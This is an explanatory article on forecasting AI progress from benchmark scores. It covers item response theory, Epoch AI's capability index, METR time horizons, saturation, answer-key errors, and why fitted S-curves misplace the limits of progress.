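Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on these, so most of the scores lie on the flat lower end of the S-curve, where a large change in difficulty barely changes the predicted score. With a slope of 1, a model 4 units below a benchmark's difficulty should score 1.8%, and one 6 units below should score 0.2%. This difference has little effect on the squared error between predicted and actual scores, which the fit minimises.

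That makes the difficulty uncertain, and because of the curve's shape, bad luck raises the estimate by more than good luck lowers it. Suppose a benchmark of 100 tasks has a true difficulty of 7 and a slope of 1, and the best model has an ability of 3. On average, the model will solve 1.8 tasks. If it solves 3, its score implies a difficulty of 6.5. If it solves 1, the implied difficulty is 7.6. About one time in six it will solve none, and then its score sets no upper limit on the difficulty. Only the penalty, or results from other models, can then stop the estimate from rising indefinitely.

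The slope is also hard to estimate from such low scores. A benchmark with half the slope and a difficulty of 11 would give the same model the same 1.8%. Until some models score well, it is hard to tell a hard benchmark with a steep slope from a much harder one with a shallow slope.

If the estimated difficulty is too high, the forecast date for reaching 50% will be too late. This is a problem for safety work, where the benchmarks of most interest may be those where models still fail almost every item. The estimate should improve once scores start to rise, but by then there is less time to prepare.

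### Human time as the measure of difficulty

METR's time horizon is closely related to IRT. The main difference is that METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a task and uses the logarithm of that time as the task's difficulty, instead of estimating difficulty from AI results.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, that take people from one second to 30 hours. They took the geometric mean of the successful human attempts at each task, or a researcher's estimate where they had no usable attempts. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. For each model separately, they fitted a logistic regression:

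P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Compared with the two-parameter model, ln h takes the place of ability and ln t takes the place of difficulty. Suppose h is one hour and β is 1. The model then has an 80% chance on tasks that take people 15 minutes, 50% on one-hour tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes. The general formula is

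80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Kwa and colleagues weighted each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, to keep groups of similar tasks from dominating the fit. A task from a family of 16 therefore counts a quarter as much as a task that is the only one in its family. After estimating the horizons, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date. Such a line means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals, about every seven months in their data.

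METR sets the difficulties in advance, so it can estimate each model on its own, and a new model's results can't change an old model's horizon. The ECI fits all models and benchmarks together, so new results may shift a model's value even when its own scores haven't changed, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Hours are easier to interpret than ECI points, but the ECI can use any benchmark with scores between 0% and 100%, including those for which nobody has timed people.

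METR's equation also differs from standard IRT by giving each model, rather than each task, its own slope. Two models' curves can then cross, so one model can have the longer 50% horizon and the other the longer 80% horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that a single slope for all models gave the best predictions on task families left out of the fit, so the separate slopes apparently added more noise than information.

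The same analysis describes a mistake in the original fitting, which included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. METR removed the penalty in March 2026, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. The penalty mattered most for the strongest models, which forecasters extrapolate from.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

How long a task takes a person depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues compared people on tasks from METR's own code repository, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The AI models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better. If every human time were twice as long, every horizon would double, but the trend's slope would not change, and the forecast date for reaching a given horizon would move by only one doubling time. Errors that vary with task length are more serious because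 they change the slope.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked for errors of this kind by testing METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They used results from 26 AI models on the 228 tasks in the enlarged set from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). They estimated each task's difficulty from these results, as IRT does, and fitted a flexible curve linking difficulty to human time.

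The curve is close to straight for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder for AI than tasks that take a few minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible version also predicted held-out data better than a straight line with a shared slope.

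Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means equal steps in log horizon can require quite unequal improvements in a model. The flat stretch mostly affects the older part of the trend, since they put GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes and frontier models passed 30 minutes long ago. If a forecaster includes those years, some of the fast growth in the trend will come from the tasks and not from faster improvement in AI.

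A horizon has no upper limit in principle, but to measure one, METR needs tasks long enough for models to fail. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

### What both methods assume

Both methods need each benchmark's difficulty to stay fixed. If developers train their models for particular benchmarks, those benchmarks become easier without a matching gain in general ability. Ho and colleagues tested for this by estimating abilities separately from benchmarks on which major developers had publicly reported results and from the remaining benchmarks. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a ninth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size, so the result is weak evidence of an effect but doesn't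 rule one out.

The biggest assumption is that a single number can describe a model's ability. If model A has higher ability than model B, the ECI equation predicts that A will do better on every benchmark. That is plainly false for some pairs, but it holds well enough to be useful. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues found that ability, difficulty and slope together accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Their ability estimates also tracked the logarithm of METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. That was good evidence that the two scales measure something in common, but the current ECI includes METR's time horizons among its benchmarks, so their agreement is no longer an independent check.

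The exceptions can be large. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests how well models identify where a photograph was taken. In data that Epoch AI published for an earlier version of the index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 release), Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Medium 3 and GPT-4.1 mini had abilities within about one point of each other. A forecaster who knew only those abilities would have predicted nearly the same score for all four on the OTIS Mock AIME mathematics test, but they scored 9%, 21%, 32% and 45%, respectively.

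Time horizons have the same weakness, because a model can be unusually good at one kind of long task. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to a little over 7, while most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. The drop came almost entirely from a few RE-Bench tasks about optimising AI systems, on which the model had done far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. The model seems to be especially good at optimisation, and a single number can't separate that from a general ability to do long tasks.

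Specialisation affects forecasts of general progress less than forecasts of one benchmark, because strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out in general progress. Predicting a single benchmark's scores from projected abilities requires the skill it tests to improve in step with general ability. Ho and colleagues advise forecasters to check this first, and suggest that where it doesn't hold, extrapolating the benchmark's own scores may work better.

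## How do task difficulty and the ceiling bend a trend?

The ECI gives each benchmark one difficulty and one slope, as if it were a single task. But most benchmarks mix tasks of many difficulties, and the mix can make scores slow down, stall or speed up even when the models' ability rises steadily.

### A score is an average of many S-curves

In the two-parameter model, a model of ability θ solves task j with probability σ(a_j(θ − b_j)). Its expected score on N tasks is the average of those probabilities:

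S(θ) = (1/N) × Σ σ(a_j(θ − b_j))

If every task has very high discrimination, a model solves every task below its ability θ and fails every task above it. Its score is then the share of tasks with difficulty below θ. As θ rises, the score follows the cumulative distribution of task difficulties, climbing steeply where there are many tasks and staying flat where there are none.

At ordinary discriminations, models sometimes fail tasks below their ability and solve tasks above it. If every task has discrimination a, the score traces the cumulative distribution of b + ε instead of b alone, where ε is logistic noise with a standard deviation of about 1.8/a. This noise alone produces an S-curve, even if every task is equally difficult.

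A wider spread of difficulties makes the S-curve shallower. If difficulties follow a bell curve with standard deviation s and every discrimination is 1, the score is close to a logistic curve with a slope of

1 / sqrt(1 + πs²/8)

If all tasks are equally difficult, the slope is 1, and a model needs 2.8 more units of ability to raise its score from 20% to 80%. The slope falls to 0.47 when task difficulty has a standard deviation of 3, and the same gain then takes 5.9 units.

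If ability rises by r units a year, the score rises each year by about

r × the average of a_j × p_j × (1 − p_j)

where p_j is the model's current chance of solving task j. As on a single logistic curve, tasks that the model solves about half the time add the most, and tasks that it nearly always solves or fails add almost nothing. A score can therefore slow down because ability is growing more slowly (r falls), or because few tasks are left that models sometimes solve and sometimes fail. The total score can't show which of the two has happened.

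The table gives expected scores on three invented benchmarks, all with a discrimination of 1. The first has every task at difficulty 3. The second has difficulties spread evenly from −2 to 8. The third has 60% of its tasks at difficulty 0 and 40% at difficulty 6.

| Ability | All tasks at 3 | Even spread, −2 to 8 | 60% at 0, 40% at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| 0 | 5% | 21% | 30% |
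| 2 | 27% | 40% | 54% |
| 4 | 73% | 60% | 64% |
| 6 | 95% | 79% | 80% |
| 8 | 99% | 93% | 95% |

On the first benchmark, scores jump by 46 points between abilities 2 and 4, which might look like a breakthrough. On the second, scores rise by about 19 points per step through the middle, so a straight line would be the right curve for most of the range. On the third, gains fall from 23 points per step to 10 and then recover to 16, so progress appears to slow and then speed up again, even though ability rose evenly throughout.

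### Forecasting from the false plateau

Suppose ability on the two-cluster benchmark rises by one unit a year, and a forecaster has six yearly scores, from ability −2 to ability 3. The scores are 7%, 16%, 30%, 44%, 54% and 59%. Growth has slowed from 14 points a year to 5. The next table shows what several common fits predict.

| Method, using scores up to ability 3 | At ability 4 | At ability 6 | At ability 8 |
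|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 64% | 80% | 95% |
| Line through all six scores, clipped | 74% | 96% | 100% |
| Line through the last two scores | 65% | 76% | 86% |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 100% | 76% | 90% | 97% |
| Logistic with a ceiling estimated from the scores | 61% | 62% | 62% |

The logistic curve with an estimated ceiling fits best by far, passing within about a third of a point of every score. It also gives the worst long-range forecast, because the slowdown in the gap between the clusters produces an estimated ceiling of 62%, which models pass within a year. The line through all six scores and the ordinary logistic curve instead extend the fast growth from the easy cluster, and their forecasts are 10 to 12 points too high a year later.

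The line through the last two scores is the most accurate at abilities 4 and 6, but only by luck. It extends the slow growth of the plateau, and scores keep growing slowly for a while before models begin to solve the hard tasks.

Extrapolating ability doesn't solve the problem by itself. Even a perfect forecast of ability would give the same predictions as the ordinary logistic curve if we converted it to scores using a single difficulty and slope for the benchmark, fitted to these six scores.

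A forecaster with results for individual tasks can do better. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) argues that no single curve suits a set of tasks that vary widely in difficulty. Its method is to run a series of small models of increasing size, group the tasks whose success rates rise similarly, and set a minimum group size to limit noise.

Grouping would find the two clusters here, but the difficulty of the hard cluster would remain uncertain because nearly every model fails those tasks. If the benchmark has 100 tasks, a model of ability 3 solves about two of the 40 hard ones on average. The forecast date of the recovery differs by a year and a half depending on whether the model happens to solve one or four.

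### How real benchmarks mix their tasks

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark as a set of equally weighted points on a difficulty scale. Where there is a gap between points, even a substantial improvement in a model's ability may barely move its score. The paper proposes estimating task difficulties with IRT and then checking two quantities. The first is the largest gap between neighbouring tasks, which is 6 units in the two-cluster example. The second is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that tasks would have to move along the scale to match a chosen target distribution. Tasks in the two-cluster benchmark would have to move 1.4 units on average to match the evenly spread one.

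A forecaster who cares about the hardest 10% of a job learns little from a benchmark drawn mainly from the easier 90%, even if its scores rise smoothly.

According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), capable models usually solve most of a benchmark's tasks quickly but take much longer to solve a small set of hard ones. These hard tasks make the final gains slower than an ordinary logistic curve predicts. For example, if 90% of tasks have difficulty 0 and 10% have difficulty 6, a model of ability 6 scores 95%. It would score 99.8% if every task had difficulty 0. A forecaster may see scores reach 85% quickly and then wait years for the remaining 15 points.

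Some benchmarks have few easy tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compared each benchmark's easiest tasks with its mid-range tasks, those that 30% to 70% of agents pass. The two sets overlapped by 95% on SWE-bench Mini and 93% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. On both, agents failed many of the easiest tasks. The overlap was only 56% on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, where the easiest set included tasks that most agents pass. Two benchmarks with similar average scores can therefore have quite different numbers of easy tasks already solved and hard tasks remaining.

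Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, studied how models' answers to individual questions go from wrong to right. They ran six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, 20 times each on each question from six benchmarks. They ordered the models by overall performance on each benchmark and fitted each question's results with a curve that could only stay flat or rise. Among questions that models got better at, the switch came earlier in this ordering on GSM8K and MATH than on GPQA and PopQA, a set of factual questions. It was most gradual on GPQA. On PopQA, 62% of questions had flat curves, so the other 38% produced essentially all of the rise in score.

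Their results also cast doubt on the derivation's assumption that a more able model has a better chance on every task. They flagged questions on which weaker models beat stronger ones by more than chance would easily explain. These made up 48% to 58% of GPQA's questions and 4% to 8% of MATH's, depending on the set of models used. Their threshold can flag up to about 5% of sound questions by chance, so the MATH figure is close to what chance alone could produce, while the GPQA figure is far above it. The GPQA figure comes from fairly small models, and a flag doesn't prove that a question is faulty, but a smooth curve for GPQA's total score clearly hides many questions on which success doesn't rise steadily with ability.

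### Bad answer keys, impossible tasks and guesses

A task with no correct answer behaves like one of infinite difficulty. So does a sound task with the wrong answer in the key, at least for a model that answers correctly. If the floor is c and the ceiling is d, the reported score is

y = c + (d − c) × S(θ)

where S(θ) is now the average over sound tasks, with guessing removed. The rescaling that Epoch AI does before fitting the ECI recovers S(θ) as (y − c)/(d − c). The error rates it uses for the old version of FrontierMath, 43% in the main set (Tiers 1–3) and 40% in the hardest problems (Tier 4), imply ceilings of 57% and 60%.

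Epoch AI's estimates of FrontierMath's error rate rose considerably. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) cited an original estimate of 7% and assumed 10%. In May 2026, a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's revision a month later addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

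Before anyone noticed the errors, the flawed problems looked much like a cluster of very hard ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI did 32 runs of GPT-5 on Tiers 1–3. The model solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% at least once across all 32. The first doubling of the number of runs added 5.4 percentage points, and the last added 1.5. Epoch AI then picked ten problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each, but it solved none of them. Across all recorded runs of every model, 165 of the 290 problems (57%) had been solved at least once.

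Epoch AI estimated that this share would level off below 70% even with many more runs. After allowing for a 10% error rate, it concluded that 20% of the problems were probably too hard for the models of the day. The later audit suggests that much of the gap was instead due to flawed problems. The 57% that models had solved equals the ceiling that Epoch AI now uses, so they may already have solved most of the sound problems at least once. The exact match is partly coincidence, since a model can get the expected answer to a flawed problem, and some sound problems had surely gone unsolved. Still, repeated runs can't distinguish an impossible problem from a very hard one, so someone has to check the problems themselves.

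### How a wrong ceiling changes the logit

When the floor is 0, the logit of a score y adjusted for a ceiling d is ln(y/(d − y)). The table compares the same scores under the ordinary 100% ceiling, the 90% ceiling that Epoch AI once thought conservative, and the 57% ceiling it now uses.

| Reported score | Logit with a 100% ceiling | With a 90% ceiling | With a 57% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | −0.99 | −0.85 | −0.11 |
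| 40% | −0.41 | −0.22 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.22 | 1.97 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.45 | 3.31 |

The choice of ceiling shifts the logit by 0.9 at a score of 27% and by 3.1 at 55%, so it changes the slope of the trend as well as its level.

GPT-5 scored 27% on FrontierMath in August 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 50% on the same version for GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026. With a 100% ceiling, the gain is one logit and the newer model is halfway to the highest possible score. With a 57% ceiling, the gain is two logits and the model has already reached 88% of the highest possible score. If the ceiling is 57%, a forecaster who assumes 100% would underestimate how fast models had been improving and overestimate the room for further gains. In October 2025, Epoch AI projected that scores would reach 70% in the first half of 2026, which would be impossible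 under a 57% ceiling.

The correction matters in Tier 4 too, where GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old version. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the corrected problems and Claude Fable 5 scored 13 points higher. Both scores exceed the 60% ceiling that Epoch AI assigns to the old version. A forecaster who joined the old and new scores without rescaling would mistake some of the increase caused by the corrections for progress in AI.

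The ceiling is less strict when models can guess what the question writer had in mind. In a post on NYU's website, one of GPQA's creators explains how to estimate a ceiling by having experts answer each other's questions. The experts agreed with the writer on 65% of the full set. In a quarter of the disagreements, the expert described making a mistake, which raises agreement to 74%, so up to 26% of the full set might be faulty.

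GPQA Diamond, the part most people use, keeps only the 198 questions on which both checking experts got the expected answer, or one did and the other made a clear mistake. Its share of sound questions should lie between 74% and 100%, and the creator guesses that it is near the top of that range. But questions with typographical errors or common misconceptions can still have a predictable "right" answer. The post describes a physics question with faulty wording and a wrong formula that experts answered as the writer intended. Once a model's score has passed the ceiling, further gains come increasingly from predicting writers' mistakes.

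Current scores suggest this may be happening. According to labindex, a site that tracks AI benchmarks, Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of the Diamond questions, or roughly 16, may be invalid. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* puts GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, or about 191 correct answers. If 16 questions are invalid, the model must have matched the key on at least 9 of them, though random guessing would match only about 4. Either fewer questions are invalid, or the model can often predict which wrong answer the key contains.

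### Which benchmarks saturate?

Akhtar and colleagues' count of 29 saturated benchmarks out of 60 depends on how they measured the gap between the leading models. Akhtar and colleagues started with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports by major developers, kept mainly text benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports, and added others to cover more languages and formats. The final 60 were between 1 and 114 months old. For each one they calculated

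index = exp(−((s_1 − s_5)/SE)²)

where s_1 and s_5 are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the standard error of the difference. An index near 1 means that the top five are practically tied, and the study counts anything from 0.7 up as high or very high saturation.

The study's saturation index uses a standard error calculated as if a benchmark with n questions had only √n, so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the comparison. This makes small gaps between scores look much less certain than they are. In the study's data, the top five scores on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, ranged from 82.9% to 87.7%. The formula gives an index of 0.88, which counts as high saturation, but using the full number of questions gives 0.16, which counts as low. Across the study, using the full number left only 18% of benchmarks in their original category out of five, though their ranking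 stayed similar. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated.

Age and size predicted saturation most consistently, and older and smaller benchmarks were closer to it. Some of the size effect comes from the formula, because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index. Akhtar and colleagues attribute the age effect to developers repeatedly optimising for the same tests. The same pattern would appear if models simply became too capable for a fixed set of tasks, and the study's data can't separate the two explanations.

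Several popular precautions against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, although only 8 of the 60 were private. Free-form answers did no better than multiple choice, and varied wording did no better than templates. Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation longer, but Akhtar and colleagues list differences in age as a possible confounder. Multilingual benchmarks also looked more durable, largely because they were newer. Benchmarks that keep adding new or adversarial questions may be another exception, though the researchers base this on a few cases. That would fit the derivation above, in which a benchmark stays informative only while it has tasks near the current models' ability.

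### Did GPQA Diamond show AI progress slowing?

In March 2026, the essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticised the management professor Ethan Mollick for fitting exponential curves to four benchmarks scored as percentages. The first was GPQA Diamond, where scores had risen from about 12% to 94%. The latest eight models scored below the exponential curve, and an S-curve would have fitted better. The essay concluded that the chart, taken at face value, was "evidence for logistic, slowing improvement in AI over time."

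The essay is right about the exponential curves. Mollick's curve for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, would have passed 100% around 21 April. But the essay's conclusion about AI doesn't follow, because steadily rising ability also produces a logistic curve on a benchmark like this. The essay mentions a possible ceiling effect only briefly.

GPQA scores show no sign of a slowdown in logits after correcting for the test's 25% guessing floor. GPT-4 scored 38.8% in the original GPQA paper, and GPT-5 scored 85.4% in Akhtar and colleagues' data. The corrected logit rose by 2.9 over the 2.4 years between their releases, or 1.2 a year. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out about six months after GPT-5 and scored 94.1%, according to labindex. That gain is less than 9 points but a full logit, or about 1.9 logits a year. With only 198 questions, it has a standard error of nearly 0.4 logits, so it isn't good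 evidence of a speed-up. If the true ceiling is below 100%, the recent gain is even larger in logits.

ECI, Epoch AI's index of scores on many benchmarks, shows no slowdown that matches GPQA's. Epoch AI found that the record ECI among reasoning models rose in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year, from September 2024 to June 2026. Its figures for individual models give a rise of 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, while GPQA scores still had plenty of room to rise, and 14.9 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 Pro, when GPQA flattened. The index includes GPQA Diamond, but it also includes many benchmarks on which models could still improve. It is harder to say whether equal gains in ECI are equal gains in ability.

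The contrast grew after the essay appeared. Vals AI, which tests all models the same way, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 95.45% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20% on its *GPQA Diamond* page, a difference of half a question. But GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI is 6.5 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which is more than five months of progress at the current rate. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because it is saturated.

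The essay's case is stronger on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, because no model had reached 40% and scores were still far from the cap. The essay reports no acceleration there and suggests that a straight line would fit about as well as the exponential curve. But the chart had only nine scores, and steady progress would produce a straight line on a benchmark whose questions are evenly spread in difficulty. Without an estimate of how hard the remaining questions are, those nine scores can't show whether models were improving faster or more slowly than before.

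## Can a fitted S-curve show where progress will stop?

Forecasters who fit an S-curve to benchmark scores usually know its limit, which is 100%, or somewhat lower if the answer key has errors. Time horizons have no such cap, so anyone who fits an S-curve to them has to estimate the limit from the data, along with the growth rate and the turning point, the date when growth starts slowing down. The fitted limit is easily mistaken for an estimate of how far AI will get. The same problem arises with benchmark scores if the forecaster uses software to estimate the ceiling instead of setting it in advance.

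### Early data say little about the limit

Sandberg and colleagues start from the equation for logistic growth:

y′ = k × (1 − y/L) × y

Here y′ is the speed at which y grows, k is the early growth rate and L is the limit. While y is a tiny fraction of L, the bracket is close to 1 and y grows exponentially. As y approaches L, the bracket shrinks to 0 and growth stops. Other S-curves replace the bracket with a different damping term, H(y), which starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the limit:

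y′ = k × H(y) × y

Early data give a good estimate of k because H is still close to 1. But L affects the curve only through H, so it has almost no effect on early data. Suppose y is now 1. If the limit L is 20, y is growing at 95% of its early rate, and if L is 200, at 99.5%. A forecaster would have to measure the growth rate to within a few percent to detect this tenfold difference in the limit.

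For some S-curves, even perfect measurements wouldn't help. Sandberg and colleagues give the example

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

which stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half the limit. A curve with a limit of 5 and a curve with a limit of 50 are then identical until y reaches 2.5. No amount of data from below that level can separate them.

Three exact measurements are enough to determine a logistic curve, but the resulting forecast assumes that damping grows in proportion to y from the start. In one of the paper's simulated epidemics, 10% of the population differs from the other 90% in immunity and incubation period. Two quite different settings of those values produce the same case counts for 18 days and very different ones afterwards, so a logistic fit on day 18 would give the same forecast for both.

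### Why the turning point lands near the present

Measurement error makes the problem worse. Suppose a quantity measures 2, 4 and 8 in three successive years. It doubles each year, so a logistic fit gives no limit. The table shows the limit it gives if the third measurement comes out slightly lower.

| Third measurement | Fitted limit | Turning point |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | never |
| 7.5 | 32 | 19 months after the third measurement |
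| 7 | 16 | 4 months after |
| 6 | 8 | a year before |

An error of 6% is enough to give the fitted curve a limit where there was none, and an error of 12.5% puts the turning point only a few months away. If the third measurement is above 8, no logistic curve passes through all three.

Sandberg and colleagues saw the same pattern when they refitted a logistic curve to a simulated epidemic as new cases arrived. The estimated turning point kept moving forward with the forecast date until the epidemic reached its real turning point. Early estimates of the limit tend to be about twice the current level, and a logistic curve turns at half its limit, so the fit places the turning point at roughly the present. They advise treating such an estimate as a lower bound on the true limit, unless one has reason to think that damping was already strong at low levels.

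Forecasters have repeatedly made this mistake with real trends. In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept announcing an imminent peak while production rose. A July 2020 paper on COVID-19 predicted a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide, but there had been at least ten times as many by September 2021.

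Outside information about the curve, such as its growth rate, helps in estimating its limit. Sandberg and colleagues simulated five noisy measurements taken before the turning point of a logistic curve with a limit of 1. Over 500 trials, the average estimate of the limit was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. The test probably overstates the accuracy of these estimates, because the method assumed in advance that the limit lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the true value.

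Knowing the limit helps more. The paper discusses a rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable once the measured value passes a third of its limit. According to the paper, this rule might be trustworthy only when independent evidence fixes the limit. A benchmark with a sound answer key has a limit of 100%, so the rule would apply to scores above about 33%. Even then, the mix of task difficulties could make the top half of the curve quite different from the bottom half.

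### Software benchmarks that seemed to stop below 80%

A commenter on an online forum fitted logistic and probit curves to four rankings of AI models on software tasks, and estimated the ceilings from the data. All of the curves levelled off below 80%. If those ceilings were real, more than a fifth of the tasks would be impossible for any model.

The commenter didn't believe that so many tasks were unsolvable, and thought it more likely that slowing improvement had lowered the fitted ceilings. Epoch AI's review of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified found an error rate of 5% to 10%, which would put the ceiling at 90% to 95%. According to *SWE-Bench Progression Timeline*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench in November 2025, while three other leading models scored between 76% and 78%. Claude Opus 4.5's score is only a little above the fitted ceilings, so the error rate is better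 evidence that they were too low.

Scores near 80% didn't mean that models had stopped improving. Claude Opus 4.6, released about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had practically the same score on SWE-bench Verified, 80.8%. But METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon rose from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6. These estimates are very uncertain, but they show no sign that progress stopped. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that developers have since begun to move to a harder test because scores on SWE-bench Verified were approaching its ceiling.

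The commenter also suggested a more careful use of these curves, fitting one to the lower scores and checking whether later scores arrive more slowly than it predicts. If the logarithms of task lengths follow a bell curve and time horizons grow exponentially, scores should follow a probit curve, which is symmetric around 50%. The commenter expected a weak signal from any one benchmark and proposed combining several. But a cluster of very hard tasks or a few bad answer keys would also slow the later scores, so the test works only if someone has checked the tasks.

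### Fitting an S-curve to time horizons

In METR's original time horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues considered several alternatives to exponential growth. They found that exponential growth, which is a straight line in the logarithm of the horizon, explained at least 96% of the variation between models. Linear growth and hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, both fitted poorly. They had only 12 frontier models, so they decided that curves with more parameters would probably overfit.

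They rejected a logistic curve because, as Sandberg and colleagues also point out, its early part looks just like an exponential. Without signs of levelling off, they considered it "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau." A plateau was still possible, but they couldn't estimate its timing from the data.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They say METR fitted an S-curve in its appendix and found a turning point far in the future, but the appendix reports no such fit. They fitted their own S-curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025), and found a turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

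They also tried a model with two sources of progress:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve over time, scaled by γ₁ and γ₂ respectively. The reasoning term is zero for models not trained to reason at length. The idea is that easy gains in base ability were running out when reasoning training arrived and kept overall ability growing. The fit puts the turning point for base ability at 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. The turning point for reasoning was still ahead, at 6 June 2026. The model's forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flatten.

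Ge and colleagues support the two-source idea with a theorem about the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points. The product grows exponentially before the first turning point and levels off after the last. In between, its percentage growth rate falls steadily as one S-curve after another levels off. That rate can never rise in the theorem's simplified product, whereas METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024. It can rise in the fitted model, because the model's reasoning term starts from zero and adds to an existing base. The theorem shows that a series of separate breakthroughs can look roughly exponential for a while, but it can't be used to work out how many breakthroughs are left.

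### Which curve fits best depends on the scale

Ge and colleagues compare their curves by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the fitted and measured horizons. Its square root is a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
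| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

Squared errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the models with the longest horizons, so the single S-curve's clear lead on this measure mostly reflects how well it fits those models. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that misses it by 20% is off by 27 minutes, which adds about 750 to the sum of squares. GPT-2's horizon was 2 seconds, so a curve that puts it at 20 seconds is off by a factor of ten but adds less than 0.1.

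METR fits its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so being wrong by a factor of ten counts equally for an old model and a new one. The single S-curve is fitted by minimising squared error in minutes, the same measure used to rank it in the table. It also has three parameters, one more than the exponential.

The bottom row of the table is a good reason to distrust the ranking. A model with exponential growth in both base and reasoning ability can reproduce METR's curve almost exactly if its reasoning term is negligible, so it should be able to fit about as well. Its error is more than eight times larger because Ge and colleagues fitted it to AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks, not to the horizons.

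Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair because the methods minimise different errors, and point out that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. But they go further in their conclusion, where they describe progress as "plateauing or possibly linear", which later models could contradict.

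### The next models passed the fitted limit

A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its limit, so the fitted inflection date of 6 June 2025 implies a rough limit. Around that date, the leading models had horizons of an hour and a half to two hours. The S-curve must therefore level off at around three to four hours.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
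| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

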